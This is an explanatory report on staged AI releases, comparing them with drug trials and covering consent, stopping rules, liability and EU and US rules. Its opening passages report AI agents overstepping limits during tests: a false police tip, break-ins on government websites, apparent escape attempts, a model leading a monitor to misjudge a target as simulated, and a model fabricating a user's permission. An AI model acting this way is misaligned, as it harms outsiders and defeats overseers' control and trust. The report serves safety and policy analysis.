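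One case went unnoticed for more than two months. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, and the model sent the police a tip claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, though the page described no suspect. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not sending forms. The police website marked the tip as spam, so it never reached a detective.

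Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. Longer follow-up of Claude's users would not have helped, because the evidence was in a record of the test that nobody had checked. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, US officials said after the disclosure that AI companies must notify the parties affected by such incidents. This requirement could shorten the nine days between discovery and notification, but not the 72 days before discovery.

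Searching old records takes a lot of work and can miss incidents. Anthropic first examined about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three of its four break-ins. It found the fourth in August, in records that the first search had missed, and then extended the search to about 481 million records.

Limiting what a model can reach protects outsiders more directly. Anthropic believes its four break-ins would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. After discovering Claude's unintended actions on real websites, it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* reports that the company also dropped some tests, moved others to offline copies and restricted its web tools. Offline copies are safer but may be less realistic, which makes it easier for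 a model to recognise a test.

Isolation can also fail. OpenAI had meant to isolate its agents, and a configuration error gave Anthropic's tests internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an extra safeguard that blocks apparent escape attempts before they take effect and alerts a person. In later checks, Anthropic's live blocking reliably caught the kinds of behaviour seen in the break-ins. A separate monitor that reads a model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the target as simulated.

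During a limited release, a developer can't isolate the model completely, because customers want agents that send messages and change files. The developer can require a person's approval for actions that are hard to undo, but must verify that approval outside the model, because Claude Fable 5.1 once made up a user's permission.

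## Who bears the risk and who decides when to widen a release

In any staged release, the first users face risks that nobody has measured yet, and later users benefit from what happens to them. Volunteers in a drug trial agree to this arrangement, but chatbot users often don't know about it.

### What volunteers and users are told

In the United States, an ethics board must approve a drug trial before anyone joins. Researchers then explain in writing what they will do, how long it will take and what harm they foresee, and each volunteer signs a consent form. Volunteers can leave at any time without penalty. If the trial carries more than minimal risk, the form must state whether injured volunteers will get medical care or compensation, but researchers don't have to offer either. After the fialuridine deaths, the Institute of Medicine urged the government, drug companies or both to set up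 no-fault compensation. The institute had found no negligence in that trial, so the families would have received nothing from a scheme that paid only for negligence.

These rules cover drugs and government-funded research, but generally not a software company that tries a new chatbot on its own customers. Organisations in an early-access programme at least know that the model is new, though their staff and customers may not. In an A/B test, the company usually assigns people a version without telling them about the test, and doesn't contact them later to ask how they are.

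The usual argument for releasing a model to a few people first is that doing so protects many others from harm. Suppose a new version seriously harms 1 user in 1,000. If 3,000 people try it first, about three will be harmed, and there is a 95% chance of at least one case, which could lead the company to withdraw the version. If 100 million people get it at once, about 100,000 will be harmed. This argument works only if the company can recognise the harm during the first stage. If that stage is too short, or nobody measures the right thing, the first users take the risk without protecting anyone else.

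Moti Mizrahi, a philosopher at the Florida Institute of Technology, objects that the first users never agreed to be test subjects. In *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs* (The Hill, 2023), Mizrahi imagines a drug company announcing that it will deal with a drug's known safety problems by selling it gradually. Mizrahi argues that nobody would accept this from a drug company, and that AI companies should likewise have to test their products on informed volunteers first.

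Microsoft and OpenAI both corrected faults that early users reported, so Mizrahi goes too far in calling gradual release empty as a safety measure. The complaint about consent is stronger. People who sign up for a new chatbot get something they want, unlike most healthy volunteers in a phase 1 trial, but they may not know its risks.

A company can ask users for consent and still run a valid A/B test. Drug researchers tell volunteers that they may get a placebo but not who will get it, and a chatbot company could do the same with two versions. Asking before every small change would be tiresome, but if companies asked only before large ones, OpenAI might not have asked about its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which it expected to be subtle. A company could avoid this problem with a standing panel of volunteers who agree once to receive untested versions and answer questions about their lives.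 The panel would probably attract enthusiasts and miss many of the people most at risk, so the company would still have to monitor everyone else after release.

Consent forms cannot cover bystanders. Hugging Face did not agree to take part in OpenAI's test, and pedestrians do not agree to share the road with a driverless car. Someone has to decide for them whether to accept the risk, and a public authority has a better claim to make that decision than the company that profits from the release.

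### Independent boards and interested developers

In many large drug trials, an independent monitoring board sees each group's results while the trial is running. The company usually doesn't, so it can't be swayed by early signs of success. The board can recommend stopping the trial, as the rofecoxib trial's board did. The company formally decides, but it would have to justify itself to regulators if it ignored the board.

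The Institute of Medicine thought independent monitoring was especially valuable in trials where doctors could mistake a drug's harm for the disease getting worse or the treatment working. It recommended that trial plans say in advance how doctors would tell these possibilities apart, and that somebody analyse results as they arrive instead of waiting for every patient's file. It wanted companies that run other kinds of trials without an independent monitor to show that they don't need one.

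AI developers have no equivalent board. OpenAI weighed its testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update against good A/B results, and it alone decided to launch. A developer can lose customers with each week of delay while its rivals release new models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), acknowledges that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom on safety.

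Some companies now let outside evaluators work on their premises. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes making this compulsory for the most advanced developers, and Anthropic has begun doing it voluntarily. The evaluators would have roughly an employee's access and would check whether safety practices are adequate and work as described. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the companies have not fully kept this promise, partly because they want to protect trade secrets (*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). According to techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic in 2026, and Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Even with full access, an evaluator who can only report has less power than a monitoring board, whose advice a company can hardly ignore.

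### What a usable stopping rule contains

A stopping rule is only useful if two people who read it would agree on whether the results have triggered it. Suppose a company wants to know whether a new version of its chatbot makes people dependent. It recruits 10,000 consenting adults, randomly gives half of them the new version and leaves the rest with the old one. The numbers in this example are invented.

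| Part of the rule | Too vague to use | Usable |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Signs of unhealthy use | A score above a fixed cut-off on a dependence questionnaire |
| Threshold | A worrying increase | At least 28 more cases with the new version than with the old |
| Follow-up | Several weeks | 16 weeks of use and 8 weeks afterwards, with answers from at least 90% of each group |
| Who decides | The product team | An outside panel that sees the results first and can block wider release |
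| Reversal | The company can roll back | An earlier version, checked for the same fault, is ready to take over within a day |

If 2% of people score above the cut-off with the old version, the company should expect about 100 cases in that group. A harmless new version would produce 28 or more extra cases by chance only about 2.5% of the time. The rule would stop a new version that raised the rate to 3% 92% of the time, but it would stop one that raised the rate to 2.5% only 43% of the time. A company that wants to catch the smaller increase more often needs more people. These figures assume that everyone answers and that the panel applies the rule once, at the end.

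Participants should be required to answer because those in trouble may be the first to stop responding. A missing result should also automatically delay the next stage. In the Rennes drug trial, Biotrial began giving volunteers 50 mg before the laboratory had finished measuring drug levels in the previous group.

A rule that stops after a single serious case, like those in Utah's pilots and the revised European drug guideline, suits harms that almost never happen otherwise, such as an agent deleting a customer's records without permission. It would not work for mental health crises, because some will almost certainly occur in a group of 5,000 chatbot users, whichever version they use. The panel should instead compare the total number of crises in the two groups.

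Reversing a release also needs planning. OpenAI's rollback in April 2025 returned people to a version that was also sycophantic. People who have grown attached to a chatbot may also suffer when it changes overnight, so the panel should keep following them after the switch. Similarly, several fialuridine patients became much sicker only after they had stopped taking the drug.

Staged exposure doesn't work once a developer has published a model's weights. Each copy runs on its owner's computer without contacting the developer, so old copies keep working even if the developer publishes a safer version. Owners can also train away the safeguards, and the developer has no record of how people use the copies. A developer that wants to learn from early users should therefore publish the weights only after the follow-up ends.

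### Approval on the model of drugs

Governments, rather than developers, could decide when to widen a release, as they do with drugs. *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter, 2024) defines approval regulation as the combined power to make a company run experiments before selling a product and to use the results to decide whether the company may sell it. In mathematical models of such systems by Carpenter and others, the company starts out knowing more about its product than the regulator does, but the regulator sees every experiment. The regulator usually wants stronger evidence than the company would need to launch, so the company runs more experiments than it otherwise would.

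The system also depends on conditions that AI may not meet. A drug is one molecule with one sponsor, and a regulator can usually tell who is developing it and what trials they have run. An AI model can have thousands of cheaply altered versions. A law that covers all of them will leave inspectors too little time for each, but one that covers only the original may leave a dangerous version unreviewed.

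Counting the harm is another difficulty. Carpenter uses a simple formula from insurance:

X(t) = Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N(t)

Here N(t) is the number of harmful events up to time t, Y₁ is the harm from the first event, Y₂ is the harm from the second, and X(t) is the total harm. For a drug that may damage the liver, researchers know what an event looks like and roughly what follows from it, so they can estimate both the number of events and the harm from each. For advanced AI, nobody can list all the events that matter, let alone give each a probability. Carpenter suggests that regulators also write detailed scenarios of harms that have never happened, so that they don't assume the worst past disaster is the worst possible one. But a frightening scenario should not by itself justify the strictest rule.

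This objection is weaker for the harms that staged exposure is best at finding, such as loneliness and dependence. Researchers already measure these with questionnaires and can compare groups of users. A regulator could require a trial that tests for them without knowing how likely an AI catastrophe is.

Carpenter also cites evidence that a regulator loses much of its leverage once a product is on sale. Five years after the FDA approved a group of drugs in 2008, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 further studies they had promised. More than 70% of the follow-up commitments for drugs approved between 2013 and 2016 were late by the end of 2020. An AI developer that promises to study long-term effects after general release would face the same temptation to delay, so a regulator should ask for some of the results before each wider release. Carpenter suggests that governments could begin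 with lighter rules for AI, such as registering models and reporting harm, and learn from them, though he does not reject requiring approval.

Korzekwa (2023) argues in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* that product rules rest on two assumptions, that most of the danger begins when the product goes on sale and that tests of the finished product can show whether it is safe. Korzekwa expects both to fail for advanced AI, because a model may behave well in tests and badly afterwards, and may do serious damage while its developer is still building it. The Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test, supports the second concern. However, Korzekwa accepts that product rules may be useful alongside others. Some harms, such as widespread loneliness caused by chatbots, can hardly occur before the public can use the product, so release is a sensible point at which to check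 for them.

### Liability, alone and with testing

Courts could instead make developers pay for the harm they cause, which would give them a reason to test carefully. One weakness is that a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a release would earn a company worth $500 billion a profit of $20 billion, with a 1% chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can lose at most $500 billion, so its expected loss is only $5 billion and the release looks profitable.

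In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) use an economic model in which nobody knows in advance how much an algorithm will harm others. In their model, neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing alone produces the best outcome for society. If testing is cheap, mandatory testing combined with liability comes close, even when developers can't pay for all the damage.

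The combination can work for the invented company because, if a required and reliable test shows that disaster is certain, the company has a strong reason not to release the product: doing so would cost it everything it owns. If the test shows that the product is safe, the company can release it without risking that loss. But a test for a harm that takes months to appear needs thousands of people and a long wait, so it is expensive and not fully reliable.

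Liability is also weak against small increases in common harms. In an American civil court, an injured person usually has to show that the product more likely than not caused the injury. If a chatbot raises the rate of mental health crises by 10%, it causes only about one in eleven of the crises among its users. Most users would struggle to prove their case, even if a study had conclusively established the overall increase.

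*Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an October 2026 opinion article in Common Dreams, argues that insurance and compensation funds are useless against a catastrophe that nobody can pay for afterwards, so governments need to license developers and be able to stop them beforehand. Amodei wants both regulation and liability. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes with approval, Amodei writes that obeying an AI law should not protect a company from being sued.

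### European rules

The European Union has rules for AI tests that resemble those for drug trials, but they apply to a limited set of products. Its AI Act has the strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit decisions and medical devices. Article 60 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, lets companies test some of these systems in real conditions before selling them if a national authority approves the plan. Participants must generally give informed consent and can leave without giving a reason, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A test can last six months, with one extension of up to six more. That is long enough to reveal a harm like fialuridine's, provided the company starts with few people and looks for it.

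In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the AI Act's timetable. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the main requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. Those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and toys, apply from 2 August 2028. The EU also added an article on real-world tests of AI in a further group of regulated products, including vehicles and aircraft. These tests must also follow the existing law for each product, according to *Article 60a*, an annotated text of the new provision.

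The Act also requires companies to monitor high-risk systems after sale. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that the delay covers only three sections of one chapter, and the monitoring duty is elsewhere. But the delayed sections include the rules that define a high-risk system, so the duty will probably have little effect before December 2027. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that companies also no longer have to follow a standard monitoring template, so they will have more freedom in how they monitor.

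A general chatbot usually falls outside the EU AI Act's high-risk category. Since August 2026, its provider has had to tell people that they are talking to an AI system, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). This is different from telling them that they are trying an experimental version. Developers of general-purpose models must also document their models, and developers of the most powerful ones must assess severe risks and report serious incidents. The Act does not require developers to follow a group of users for months before general release.

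### American rules and bills

The United States relies mainly on voluntary cooperation. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice. Amodei wanted the order to require tests for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, according to *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (Axios, 2026).

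Thirty days may be enough for government experts to find a dangerous ability, but their evaluation is not a trial on users. A thirty-day user trial would also end before a delayed harm like fialuridine's appeared.

WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes two bills introduced in Congress in July that would set binding rules. The Frontier Act would license independent organisations to assess developers, and would let the commerce secretary suspend development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of advanced systems to keep a way of shutting them down. This could include cutting off users, but that would not stop people from running copies of published weights.

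Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which would let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model, backed by an independent evaluator's assessment, according to an Anthropic official's statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. techtrenches.dev reports that the threshold is an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The numbers are clear, but "imminent" suits a cyberattack better than a slow rise in dependence, which might injure far more than 50 people before anyone could attribute any case to the model.

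### Would Amodei's waiting periods reveal delayed harms?

In November 2026, Amodei proposed a law requiring developers to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day version. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes both passages. The waits are meant to keep AI from improving AI faster than people can follow, not to protect early users. The table shows what waits of these lengths could reveal if people used the product from the first day and someone was watching for the right harm.

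| Harm | When it appeared | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | Within about two days of general release | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brain injury from BIA 10-2474 | Fifth or sixth day at 50 mg | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Greater wish for AI companionship, with a warm chatbot | By the end of four weeks | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Liver failure from fialuridine | After nine weeks or more | No | No | First cases |

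Amodei's waits would not by themselves provide that exposure, because they restrict only one use of a model inside the company. During a wait, a developer could release the model to millions of people, or leave it unused and learn nothing. The waits could still help reveal a model's own misbehaviour if staff used the model for other work. Fourteen days would be a clear improvement on the 24-hour check of Claude Mythos Preview, but only a third as long as the six weeks of internal use that followed.

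The waits might not slow AI research much either. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that a 60- to 90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and a 14-day wait by about two weeks. Using a model from the same research group, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These forecasts are very uncertain, but they give little reason to think that such waits would provide the years that some safety research may need.

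Häggström calls the 14-day offer inadequate and thinks Anthropic should stop unilaterally. Lifland finds waiting periods promising but wants longer ones, and supports giving the government power to block dangerous models despite expecting disputes over its judgement. An objection from techtrenches.dev is that nobody outside Anthropic is known to be checking the 14 days. Safety research is exempt, and Anthropic decides what qualifies. A log of every project that used the new model, open to the evaluators already working inside the company, would address much of this objection with little effort.
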